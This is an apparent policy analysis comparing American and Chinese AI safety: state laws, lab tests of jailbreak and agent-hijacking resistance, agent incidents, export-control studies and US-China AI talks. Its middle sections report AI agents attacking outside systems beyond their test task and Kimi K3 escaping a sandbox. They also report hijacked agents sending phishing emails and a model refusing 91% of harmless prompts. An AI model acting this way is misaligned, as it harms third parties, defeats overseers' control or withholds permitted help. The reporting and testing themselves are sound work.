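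In the United States, state laws deal most directly with catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a risk framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models used internally. China's filing rules don't cover internal use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the institute lists Illinois' SB 315 as another state law that developers have to prepare for.

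However, SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and precautions. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and gives a reason, so the law wouldn't have prevented the retreat from pause pledges. The law also makes the comparison of frameworks harder to interpret, because all five American companies publish one partly to comply with it. xAI received a failing grade despite publishing a framework.

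Federal arrangements are mostly voluntary, like the White House accord and some companies' testing agreements with CAISI. But the Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export-control directive to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, and later restricted OpenAI's Sol model. The US government can therefore stop a release that alarms it, but such an order comes after a company has built the model and doesn't specify what precautions the next company should take.

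### Safeguards that nobody can see

All these comparisons can fairly be criticized because they reward companies for publishing information. Five of the index's ten indicators for information sharing concern voluntary cooperation with outsiders, such as signing a European code of practice or answering the institute's own survey. The institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety. In the domain that relies most on model test results, Zhipu and Alibaba score higher than Meta and xAI and nearly as high as OpenAI.

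There is also some evidence of unpublished Chinese safety work. Chow, in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models frontier risks source says China promotes safety*, reports, based on one anonymous source, that DeepSeek tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks but didn't publish the results. Chinese companies also don't always control what they publish. Colville reports that Zhipu built a public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases.

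An unpublished safeguard still lowers risk if it works, so the lack of documents doesn't prove that Chinese developers are careless. But outsiders deciding whether to trust a Chinese company can't rely on safeguards they can't see. The US government therefore has good reason not to slow American developers just because DeepSeek may have run safety tests. Publishing tests also helps outsiders find mistakes in them.

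The same reply applies to American companies. The institute has to take their claims on trust and can't assess how well they protect their model weights. Major developers are also disclosing less. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has fallen from 58 to 40, according to an analysis from Fudan University. OpenAI ranked second in the safety index a few weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

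Companies with more dangerous models need to take more care. A company graded C+ that has the world's most capable model may well create more risk than one graded F whose best model is seven months older, especially if the danger is losing control of a new system. Poor safeguards at Chinese companies are a more immediate problem for misuse, because anyone can already download their models.

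## Laboratory tests of American and Chinese models

A laboratory can run the same tests on American and Chinese models, whatever their developers publish. Most of these tests measure safeguards against misuse. The tester asks for help with harmful tasks and counts how often the model gives it. Many testers also use jailbreaks, which are text designed to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A related test covers agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while working for its user.

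These tests don't measure whether a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, which is the central worry about loss of control. A model could refuse every request for help with a weapon and still break into a stranger's computer to finish a harmless task.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek and Zhipu

In September 2025, CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents based on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow a hijacker's instructions. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

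The jailbreak gap is too large for a few unusual prompts to explain. The hijacking figure is harder to interpret because it is a ratio, and 12 times a rate of 1% would be a much smaller problem than 12 times a rate of 5%. The announcement also quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates", which slightly weakens its credibility.

But an independent group found the same weakness in a later DeepSeek model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, report that V4 Pro refused every harmful request they made directly, on subjects including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Their jailbreaks succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. One had circulated on social media for use against the previous model and worked on V4 Pro unchanged. They didn't test American models, so their study can't show how DeepSeek's compare.

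Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI used 30 clearly malicious requests for help with hacking and tried 30 public jailbreaks to find the one that worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the best jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it. CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models.

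The same report found serious gaps in GLM-5.2's refusals. In ten longer tasks, CAISI asked models to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and GLM-5.2 never refused. It seems to recognise requests that sound criminal more readily than criminal work described in neutral terms. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct.

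UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking either. But the testers had switched off the American models' outer filters to measure those models' full abilities, so this test doesn't compare the two countries' safeguards.

GLM-5.2's results make the earlier DeepSeek evaluation more believable, since an agency that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would be very unlikely to have published them. They also show that the 94% figure, which describes one company's model in 2025, is a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

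### Do other tests agree?

The largest comparison comes from a public hacking contest run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to hijack 13 models, whose names the contest concealed. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both American models. Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba fell in between.

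The percentages are only roughly comparable, because contestants chose their own targets and a few skilled people had a large influence. The organisers also let Gemini reason before acting but turned reasoning off for most of the other models. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, though it is unlikely that they could have steered contestants away from particular models. The ranking probably reflects real differences. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more resistant models usually worked on the weaker ones too, while the reverse was much less common.

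Other comparisons also find large differences among American companies. In July, F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, gave Claude Sonnet 5 a security score of 93, GLM-5.2 a 47 and xAI's Grok 4.3 a 16.

A high refusal rate can also be misleading. *RefusalBench* tests models on prompts about biological research, and nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous ones. Of those nine, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of harmless prompts, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 91%. A model that refuses nearly everything is safe in a sense, but it hasn't learned to tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones, and its users have a strong reason to get around the refusals.

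Chinese benchmarks found smaller gaps, but they tested models that are now obsolete. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2023) found no gap between ChatGPT and some Chinese models in ordinary situations, but a clear one when users tried to manipulate the model. In *S-Eval* (2024), Baidu's ErnieBot 4.0 ranked first in both Chinese and English. The paper suggests that an outer filter for sensitive words may have helped. *SafeDialBench* (2025), which also tested models in both languages, found that open models often matched closed ones and that a Moonshot model led many categories in Chinese.

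V4 Pro still shows the 2023 pattern. It refuses every direct request but fails once someone tries a jailbreak. Chinese developers have clearly taught their models to refuse, but several seem not to have done the long, expensive work of attacking their own models and fixing the weaknesses they find.

### What open weights do to the comparison

CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers add for public use. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without such filters, because anyone who downloaded them would probably run them that way. This comparison is right for estimating what a criminal can get hold of, but it is biased in favour of the American companies as a measure of how carefully each company trained its model.

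Chinese companies can add filters to their own online services, and CAISI warns that tests of those services might give different results. DeepSeek's service evidently wasn't much safer, since Struppek and colleagues carried out all their attacks through it.

People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards after release, so a refusal test measures only how easy the model is to misuse through prompts alone. GLM-5.2's better refusals offer little more protection than V4 Pro's against a skilled criminal. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking is more durable, because the people who run the model want to keep that resistance.

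A company with a closed model can also block a jailbreak or ban the customer who used it. DeepSeek can improve its next model but can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. So much of the American advantage in preventing misuse comes from keeping the best models closed. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss has the same problem as the Chinese models, and a Chinese company could avoid it by closing its best model.

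### When agents attack outsiders

Few tests compare American and Chinese models on loss of control. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage of safety research in any model it tested, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. But when it started models partway through an act of sabotage, some of the results "warrant close attention".

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a self-published study, covers misalignment in models from both countries. Its American models are GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which was near the frontier by August 2026, so the study can't settle whether the leading American systems are easier to control than Chinese ones.

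The most important evidence comes from accidents. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside systems during tests, most seriously in the Hugging Face incident. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the clearest figures, from a July test in which the institute gave seven models a hacking challenge with internet access and without the developers' filters. Some agents went beyond the challenge and targeted real people and organisations.

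| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The worst attempts failed, and UK AISI found no evidence of real harm. The agents had no instructions either to deceive people or to avoid doing so, and some instructions wrongly implied that they had to go outside the challenge to solve it. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct.

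A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts and material it had left behind. The runs therefore weren't independent, and the table doesn't show that Mythos 5 misbehaves a fifth of the time. The institute's summary doesn't name the other five models, so their clean record can't be credited to Chinese developers.

Anthropic's models have some of the best results on hijacking and security tests, yet an Anthropic model took 17 of the 19 actions. The models and test conditions differed, but the contrast is a good reason not to treat resistance to misuse as a sign that a developer can control its agents.

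In the one comparable Chinese case, the American firm Frontier Security reported in August 2026 that Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox during a test. According to RANE (2026), the model exploited a network misconfiguration in sandbox software from the British institute. It reached information outside the test but, unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic models, didn't hack anyone else's website or service, as Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* points out. That is less alarming than an attack on a third party, though Kimi K3 also ignored the limits of its test.

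### Why the known cases are mostly American

One explanation is that American agents are more capable. Breaking into a well-defended company takes skill, and the best American models are much better at hacking than the best Chinese ones. Frontier Security made a similar point about Kimi K3's escape from a testing environment, warning that other strong reasoning models with the same access could probably find the same way out (*Chinese Startup Moonshot's AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*, Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026).

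A model's capability better explains whether its attacks succeed than whether it attempts them. UK AISI also counted failed attempts, so a weaker model that tried to attack somebody would have appeared in its table. GPT-5.6 Sol, another leading American model, misbehaved in far fewer runs than Mythos 5. The difference could be chance, because the Mythos runs were closely connected, or the two companies' training may have produced different tendencies.

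American models also undergo more of the tests in which such accidents happen. Anthropic and OpenAI let the British institute switch off their filters for demanding hacking tests, and American developers have far more compute to run their own agents. Suppose American and Chinese agents both misbehave in 2% of runs. If outsiders watched 500 American runs and 50 Chinese ones, they would expect ten American incidents and one Chinese incident, with a 36% chance of seeing no Chinese incident (0.98⁵⁰). Nobody has published the number of runs for either country, so nobody can calculate the real rates.

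Some incidents may also go unnoticed or undisclosed. The unsanctioned actions in the British test began on 25 July, but the institute didn't notice until 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. A developer with weaker monitoring might never have found out, and a Chinese developer that did would have had no duty to tell the public. The Kimi K3 case came to light through an American firm, which could test the model because Moonshot offers it publicly. An attack on a foreign company would probably become known through the victim, whichever country the agent came from, but a failed attempt or one that stayed inside a Chinese company's network would probably remain unknown.

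Differences in testing and disclosure probably explain much of the difference in the number of known cases, while capability helps explain why the worst American cases were so serious. If that is right, the incidents don't show that American developers are either more careless or better at controlling their models. Chinese agents may start doing the same things once they are as capable.

The tests support the claim that American developers are safer on misuse fairly well, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence is weaker for Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to hijack in the contest, and F5's score doesn't support extending the claim to xAI. Supporters of chip controls can reasonably argue that slowing Chinese developers delays the release of powerful models that anyone can misuse. The tests don't show that any American company would be better than Chinese developers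 at keeping autonomous AI systems under human control, so they don't support chip controls on that ground.

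## Studies of how Chinese industry responded to the controls

Critics often say that chip controls backfire, but they can mean different things. Chinese companies may work harder at making their own chips. Chinese researchers may learn to do more with the chips they have. Or Chinese leaders may decide that they must build superintelligence before the United States does. Evidence that one of these has happened isn't evidence for the others, and a decision to race would hurt the chances of slowing down together far more than a more efficient algorithm would.

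It is also hard to tell what the controls caused. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and launched Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that covers chips, in 2015. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The 2024 round may have been a response to the controls of 2022, or just the next step in a programme that was already growing. Even the 2019 round can't serve as a baseline from before US restrictions, because the United States had put Huawei on the Entity List a few months earlier. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the October 2022 rules, so demand for AI chips in China would have risen sharply anyway.

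Economists try to get around this with comparison groups. If research spending rises by 50% at companies affected by a control and by 30% at similar unaffected companies, they attribute only the 20-point difference to the control. The 2022 rules are hard to study this way because they affected every Chinese AI developer at once. The best studies therefore look at an older rule or at individual companies on the Entity List.

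### The 2007 rule

In 2007 the United States began to require licences for certain exports to China if the seller knew, or should have known, that they were for military use. The draft rule covered 77 categories of goods, but officials removed 18 of them after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported goods in the categories kept in the final rule with companies that had imported only goods in the removed categories.

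Relative to the comparison group, the affected companies' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by almost 90%. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55%, so sellers in other countries made up for only part of the loss. The companies' research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%, while their sales fell by 3.4%.

Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods also filed more than four times as many patents related to those goods, but from a low base. Their filings rose from about two patents a year per hundred companies to about nine.

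This is the best evidence that controls can backfire, but it has some weaknesses. Officials gave most weight to military usefulness when they chose the 18 categories, and Chinese companies in militarily useful fields might have been about to do more research anyway. The two groups' research and patenting had followed similar paths before 2007, which makes that less likely. When the researchers matched companies more closely on size, earlier research and other traits, the rise in patents held up, but they could no longer distinguish the rise in research spending from chance. The result for suppliers is less reliable because it uses tax records from 2014 to work out who was supplying whom years earlier, which leaves out suppliers that had failed by then.

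More patents also don't mean that China could make the missing goods, because a company can patent ideas about lithography without being able to build an extreme-ultraviolet machine. Liu and colleagues followed companies only until 2013 and leave open whether the extra research led to lasting gains in productivity.

### Companies on the Entity List

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used financial records from 2012 to 2024 and found that being placed on the Entity List cut a Chinese company's revenue by 58%, its assets by 36% and its workforce by 33%. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so the companies generally shrank but survived. The researchers work for MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the American government. They acknowledge that they couldn't systematically see whether listed companies moved business to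 new affiliates. If companies did, some of the lost revenue would still be in China under another name.

Chinese companies placed on American export-control lists also found other suppliers. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) tracked relationships between companies for three years before and after a listing in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The listed companies dropped American suppliers and added Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Foreign companies that already sold to them earned more, especially those based in countries allied with the United States.

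These data count relationships but don't measure quality, so a new Chinese supplier may be selling a much worse product. The extra sales by allied companies are also a separate problem from Chinese progress. Governments can stop those sales by coordinating their rules, as the Netherlands eventually did with some of ASML's machines.

The same paper found that when a Chinese customer was listed, its American suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what the market would predict. The average loss was $857 million per supplier, and the total was about $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%, and they didn't find replacement customers within three years. But Crosignani and colleagues found no significant drop in capital spending, which weakens opponents' argument that such losses will leave American companies with less money for research and so slow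 the United States as well as China. That argument is weaker still for AI chips, since Nvidia can barely meet American demand.

Studies disagree on whether being put on the U.S. Entity List makes a company more innovative. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found a decline in innovation, as did *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, by Yu, Wang and Zhang. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, by Hayakawa and Yang (2025), found no increase in research spending. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* both found that companies on the list did more research.

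| Study | Companies | Effect of being on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | 182 listed companies among about 28,000 with patents, 2006 to 2021 | fewer patents, of lower quality |
| Yu and colleagues | publicly traded companies, 2010 to 2017 | less innovation in the short term |
| Hayakawa and Yang | matched companies, 2015 to 2022 | no increase in research spending or intensity |
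| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | publicly traded manufacturers | research intensity up 16.6% the next year |
| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | publicly traded companies, 2017 to 2022 | more patents and more research spending |

Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure research. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it rises if sales fall and research spending stays the same. A drop in sales of about 14% alone would raise intensity by 16.6% (1 / 0.86 ≈ 1.16), and Albertson and colleagues found a much bigger drop than that. The paper that reports the 16.6% increase also attributes part of it to government subsidies. If that is right, Beijing paid for some of the industry's response, and the success of that response depends partly on how well officials choose what to fund.

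The decline that Cao and colleagues found came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors, which suggests that losing collaborators hurt more than losing parts. The decline was smaller at companies that already had many patents. The effects also spread to companies that weren't listed. Patenting fell slightly in the fields that use the listed companies' technology but rose slightly in the fields that supply it. The 2007 study similarly found that Chinese suppliers filed more patents related to the controlled goods.

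Controls on AI chips resemble the 2007 rule more than the Entity List. A listed company loses access to nearly everything American, while a Chinese AI company under the chip rules loses one vital input but can keep its other suppliers and many of its research contacts. The study of the 2007 rule, which had the more worrying result, is therefore the more relevant one. However, nearly all of this evidence predates the 2022 chip rules, and none of the studies measures the effect of those rules on AI.

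### Homemade chips and the ones Beijing turned down

The controls have probably made China work harder on chips, but so far the extra work hasn't made up for the American chips it couldn't buy. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies have made about 900,000 H100-equivalents in total. Rough estimates of what China would buy from America without the controls range from two to five million a year. Even if all the Chinese chips existed only because of the controls, China almost certainly has less compute now than if it had been free to buy American chips.

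Whether the controls backfire therefore depends on timing. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei alone would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If the controls caused much of that, they would have slowed China in the 2020s and sped it up in the 2030s. Whether that is a good trade-off depends, as the Brookings analysts argued, on when superintelligence arrives.

Chinese executives' complaints about a shortage of compute suggest that the controls hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for his company, but the ban on advanced chips was. Executives may exaggerate the shortage because they want American chips, but they also have reasons to play it down, since they have to impress investors as well as officials who want to hear that Chinese chips are good enough. An AI developer who reports a shortage this year may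 not know whether it will lead to better Chinese chips in ten years.

Beijing's own resistance to Nvidia's chips is more revealing. In July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it would resume sales of the H20, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it, and did the same with the far more powerful H200 after Washington allowed sales of it.

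This is a problem for the strategy of selling China chips to keep it dependent. Chinese companies clearly want American chips, judging by the applications to send them 3.4 million in six months. But the strategy also needs the Chinese government to let them become dependent, which it seems unwilling to do. Critics say the controls give Huawei a protected market, but removing them wouldn't necessarily end that protection, because Beijing can tell companies not to buy from Nvidia.

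The refusal also weakens the claim that today's controls drive China towards self-sufficiency, since China kept pursuing it when Washington relaxed them. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, note that China's five-year plans of 2016 and 2021 already made technological self-reliance a national priority. Past controls, especially the H20 ban, probably strengthened that priority. If so, most of the damage has already happened, and selling more chips now won't undo it.

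Another explanation, which McGuire favoured for the H20, is that China was holding out for better chips. The fee and testing requirements on the H200 may also have put buyers off. If Beijing would accept Nvidia's newest chips, its refusal of older ones is weaker evidence of how much it values independence. The refusal would still mean that China thinks it can wait.

### Efficient algorithms and open models

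DeepSeek, the usual example of scarcity leading to better algorithms, had an obvious reason to get as much as it could out of its H800s. But companies with plenty of chips also want efficiency, because it saves them money. Stanford's AI Index, which Jin and colleagues cite, found that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. This trend was worldwide, so scarcity in China can't explain most of it.

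To look for a Chinese response, Jin and colleagues counted research papers on efficiency topics, such as compressing models and running them on small devices. They found that China's output of these papers grew relative to America's after the 2022 controls. Their main comparison uses the number of papers rather than their share of each country's AI research, so China's count would rise with its total output of AI papers even if the share about efficiency stayed the same. That total has been growing quickly, which could account for much of the result.

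Efficient methods may not close the gap between China and the United States, even if the controls encouraged them. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and American companies can apply them to many more chips. If a new method doubles what everyone can do with a chip, the ratio between what the two countries can do stays the same. China gains ground only if its developers keep the method to themselves or if American companies already had one as good.

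The paper is mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify. It argues that a country has more reason to support these models if it is worried about losing access to American technology. To test this, the researchers counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in the five weeks before and after each of four American policy decisions between 2022 and 2024. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes to work on it. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the group the researchers associate with China, and by 0.012 in the group they associate with the United States. The difference is about one extra fork of each project every eight weeks.

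The study used an unreliable method to separate Chinese from American activity. It assigned every fork made before 18:00 to China and every later one to the United States. GitHub's records normally use Universal Time, so the "Chinese" group would include the whole European working day and the American morning. Those 18 hours would pick up most of any worldwide surge of interest in language models, such as the one that followed DeepSeek's release of V3 within five weeks of the December 2024 controls. Also, one of the four decisions, the CHIPS Act, was mainly a subsidy for American factories, not a control.

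The researchers compared language-model projects with other software, which accounts for general growth in GitHub use. They found the largest differences around the decisions that restricted access to advanced chips. This is some evidence of a Chinese response, but too weak to show that the controls created China's open models. The Chinese government was encouraging open-source software before 2022, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had commercial reasons to publish their models, such as winning users from better-known American companies.

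A developer without enough chips to serve its customers has an extra reason to publish its model so that they can run it on their own chips. If chip controls have pushed Chinese companies to do this, the controls have slowed the development of Chinese models but also made those models easier to misuse.

### Whether Chinese leaders are racing to superintelligence

Controls would backfire most dangerously if they convinced Chinese leaders that they had to win a race. Rendall and colleagues think Beijing isn't racing yet but might start if it comes to believe that the United States is. As evidence for the other side, they cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans were taking notice.

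Part of the disagreement is about whose aims count. Some people at Chinese companies, such as the DeepSeek researcher who feels trapped in an arms race, plainly expect very powerful AI, but the Communist Party may not share their expectations. Government plans mostly treat AI as a tool for modernising the economy. The "AI Plus" policy of 2025 is largely about spreading it through industry and public services. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026, Xi Jinping called for open-source development, cooperation and sharing. A government that expected the first superintelligence to rule the world would be unlikely to encourage its companies to give away their best work. But openness is also a sensible tactic for a country that is behind, and Alibaba has started to keep some of its strongest models closed.

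China's reluctance to buy the H200 is probably better evidence of what its leaders expect from AI than any speech. If they thought that superintelligence was two or three years away and would settle the contest with America, they should have bought every good chip they could get and worried about Huawei later. Instead they gave up compute now in the hope of building a stronger chip industry, as leaders planning for a long competition would. This isn't conclusive, because they may have been counting on smuggled and rented chips to fill the gap, or bargaining for something better. A frightening American breakthrough might also change their minds within a month.

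None of the studies here tests whether the controls have made such a change more likely. It would be difficult to design one that did, because the controls arrived along with a lot of American talk about winning. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, and President Trump says that whoever wins AI wins. If Beijing did begin a crash programme, it could be responding to the chips it can't buy, to this talk, or to what American models had become able to do. The United States would lose much less by dropping the talk than by dropping the controls.

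## The record of retaliation and talks between Washington and Beijing

If chip controls stop China from agreeing to anything on AI, talks should stall when Washington tightens the controls and pick up when it loosens them. Washington has done both several times since 2024, so one can compare its export policy with the progress of the talks.

| Date | American or joint move | China's response | AI talks |
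|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | the 2022 and 2023 chip rules are in force | complains about the rules | one meeting in Geneva |
| November 2024 | no major change | none apparent | presidents agree that people must control nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US controls high-bandwidth memory and more tools | bans exports of several minerals to the US | none apparent |
| April 2025 | US raises tariffs, then restricts the H20 | controls seven rare earths after the tariffs | none apparent |
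| September to October 2025 | US extends the Entity List to subsidiaries | broadens its rare-earth controls | none apparent |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | US suspends that extension and eases H200 sales | suspends its own measures, but discourages H200 purchases | none apparent |
| September 2026 | both sides extend their trade truce | joins in the extension | first dialogue under Trump, and a deal on an incident channel |
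| November 2026 | US restricts rented chips | threatens countermeasures, but keeps its mineral ban suspended | Xi asks for more coordination, and another round is due |

Tariffs caused some of these moves, so the table can't isolate the effect of chip controls.

### The Geneva meeting and the nuclear statement

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first formal talks on AI, seven months after the United States had tightened its chip rules. According to McGuire, the Chinese diplomats used the meeting to complain about those rules. This is probably the best evidence that controls hinder safety talks. The two governments don't seem to have held another official AI meeting for more than two years.

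But in November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. Beijing made this promise even though it had objected to the US chip controls in May and the United States hadn't lifted them. The promise brought China no chips, which fits badly with McGuire's view that Chinese leaders treat safety talks as a way to get technology.

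The promise not to let a machine decide when to launch missiles was easy to make, though, because neither government was known to want that. Either may still refuse to give up something it does want, such as a more capable model.

The following month, the United States added controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools. China then banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and defence systems. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for the American restrictions. It is the Chinese countermeasure with the clearest link to chip controls.

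### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, motors and electronics, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025, Beijing put export controls on seven of them, mainly in response to the tariffs President Trump had just announced on goods from around the world. The American letter restricting Nvidia's H20 chip came a few days later.

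The next round had more to do with export controls. In September the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries of listed firms, bringing many more Chinese businesses under them. In October China broadened its rare-earth controls. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month and reached an understanding on trade. In November, VOA reports, China suspended its measures for a year. The United States suspended the extension to subsidiaries, also for a year.

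This looks like a case of Chinese pressure changing an American export control. Lutnick had already linked the return of H20 sales that summer to rare-earth magnets. The evidence for a direct trade isn't perfect, because the Busan understanding also covered tariffs and Trump had other reasons to let Nvidia sell chips. But China had found something the United States badly needed, and Washington backed down on the Entity List within weeks of China's October move.

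Beijing was willing to talk in October 2025, and it used the talks to get a control suspended. For supporters of denial, that may be a bigger problem than a Chinese refusal to talk.

The truce didn't lead quickly to talks about AI. The United States loosened its rules on the H200 that winter, but the next official AI dialogue didn't take place until September 2026. If the controls had been the main obstacle, loosening them might have brought talks sooner. The delay isn't conclusive, however, because the two governments may have needed to settle their trade dispute before discussing anything else.

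### Two summits and a first dialogue

The clearest result of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was a Board of Trade, a standing body for managing trade between the two countries. Trump later credited it with bringing "greater balance" to the relationship.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) cites China's commerce ministry as saying that the two countries held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism in September, during an eighth round of trade talks in the United States. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also run the trade negotiations, led the dialogue.

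Having the same people handle both subjects makes it easier to trade chips for safety commitments, which McGuire wants to avoid. It also means a dispute over tariffs could end the AI talks.

Trump publicly played down any agreement. On 24 September, the day before the Washington summit ended, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) contrasts this with what his own officials were discussing.

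At the summit, the two governments then agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session in November. They described these agreements in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, and differed mainly in vocabulary. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept calling it AI.

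An incident channel between the two governments could be useful. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would persuade the other that it wasn't one. A phone call from an official the other side already knew might help.

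But a channel needs agreed rules. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks in the same article whether the text defines an incident and who would sit at each end of the channel. A stolen model, a hacking attack and a market crash could all qualify as incidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says the two sides agreed only "in principle to explore" the arrangement, and that its scope and operation were still unclear two months after the summit.

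The United States had spent most of the year approving licences for the H200, so the September agreements don't show whether talks can survive tighter controls. They are consistent with the view that looser controls help talks, but also with the view that the summer's hacking incidents had frightened both governments.

### A chip rule on the way to Shenzhen

On November 10, 2026, Bessent said in a speech that the United States and China would keep competing on AI but had to work together to reduce its risks. He expected the next dialogue to cover methods for testing models and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

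Six days later, just before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the United States issued its rule on rented chips, the newest restriction on Chinese AI developers. Bessent was in charge of talking to China about AI, and his department had also helped write the rule.

China's commerce ministry said the next day that it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. The rule still took effect on 19 November, the day the two leaders met.

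The meeting was still friendly. Xi welcomed Trump at the airport on the 18th, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. According to the official Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Its summary of his remarks doesn't mention chips. Beijing left the complaints to its foreign and commerce ministries.

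One reason for the silence on chips may be that summits deal in generalities. Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, told The Straits Times that the silence wasn't surprising, given Beijing's emphasis on the broad direction of relations. But if Chinese leaders thought new chip controls made safety talks pointless, the summit was a natural moment to say so, and Xi instead asked for more talks.

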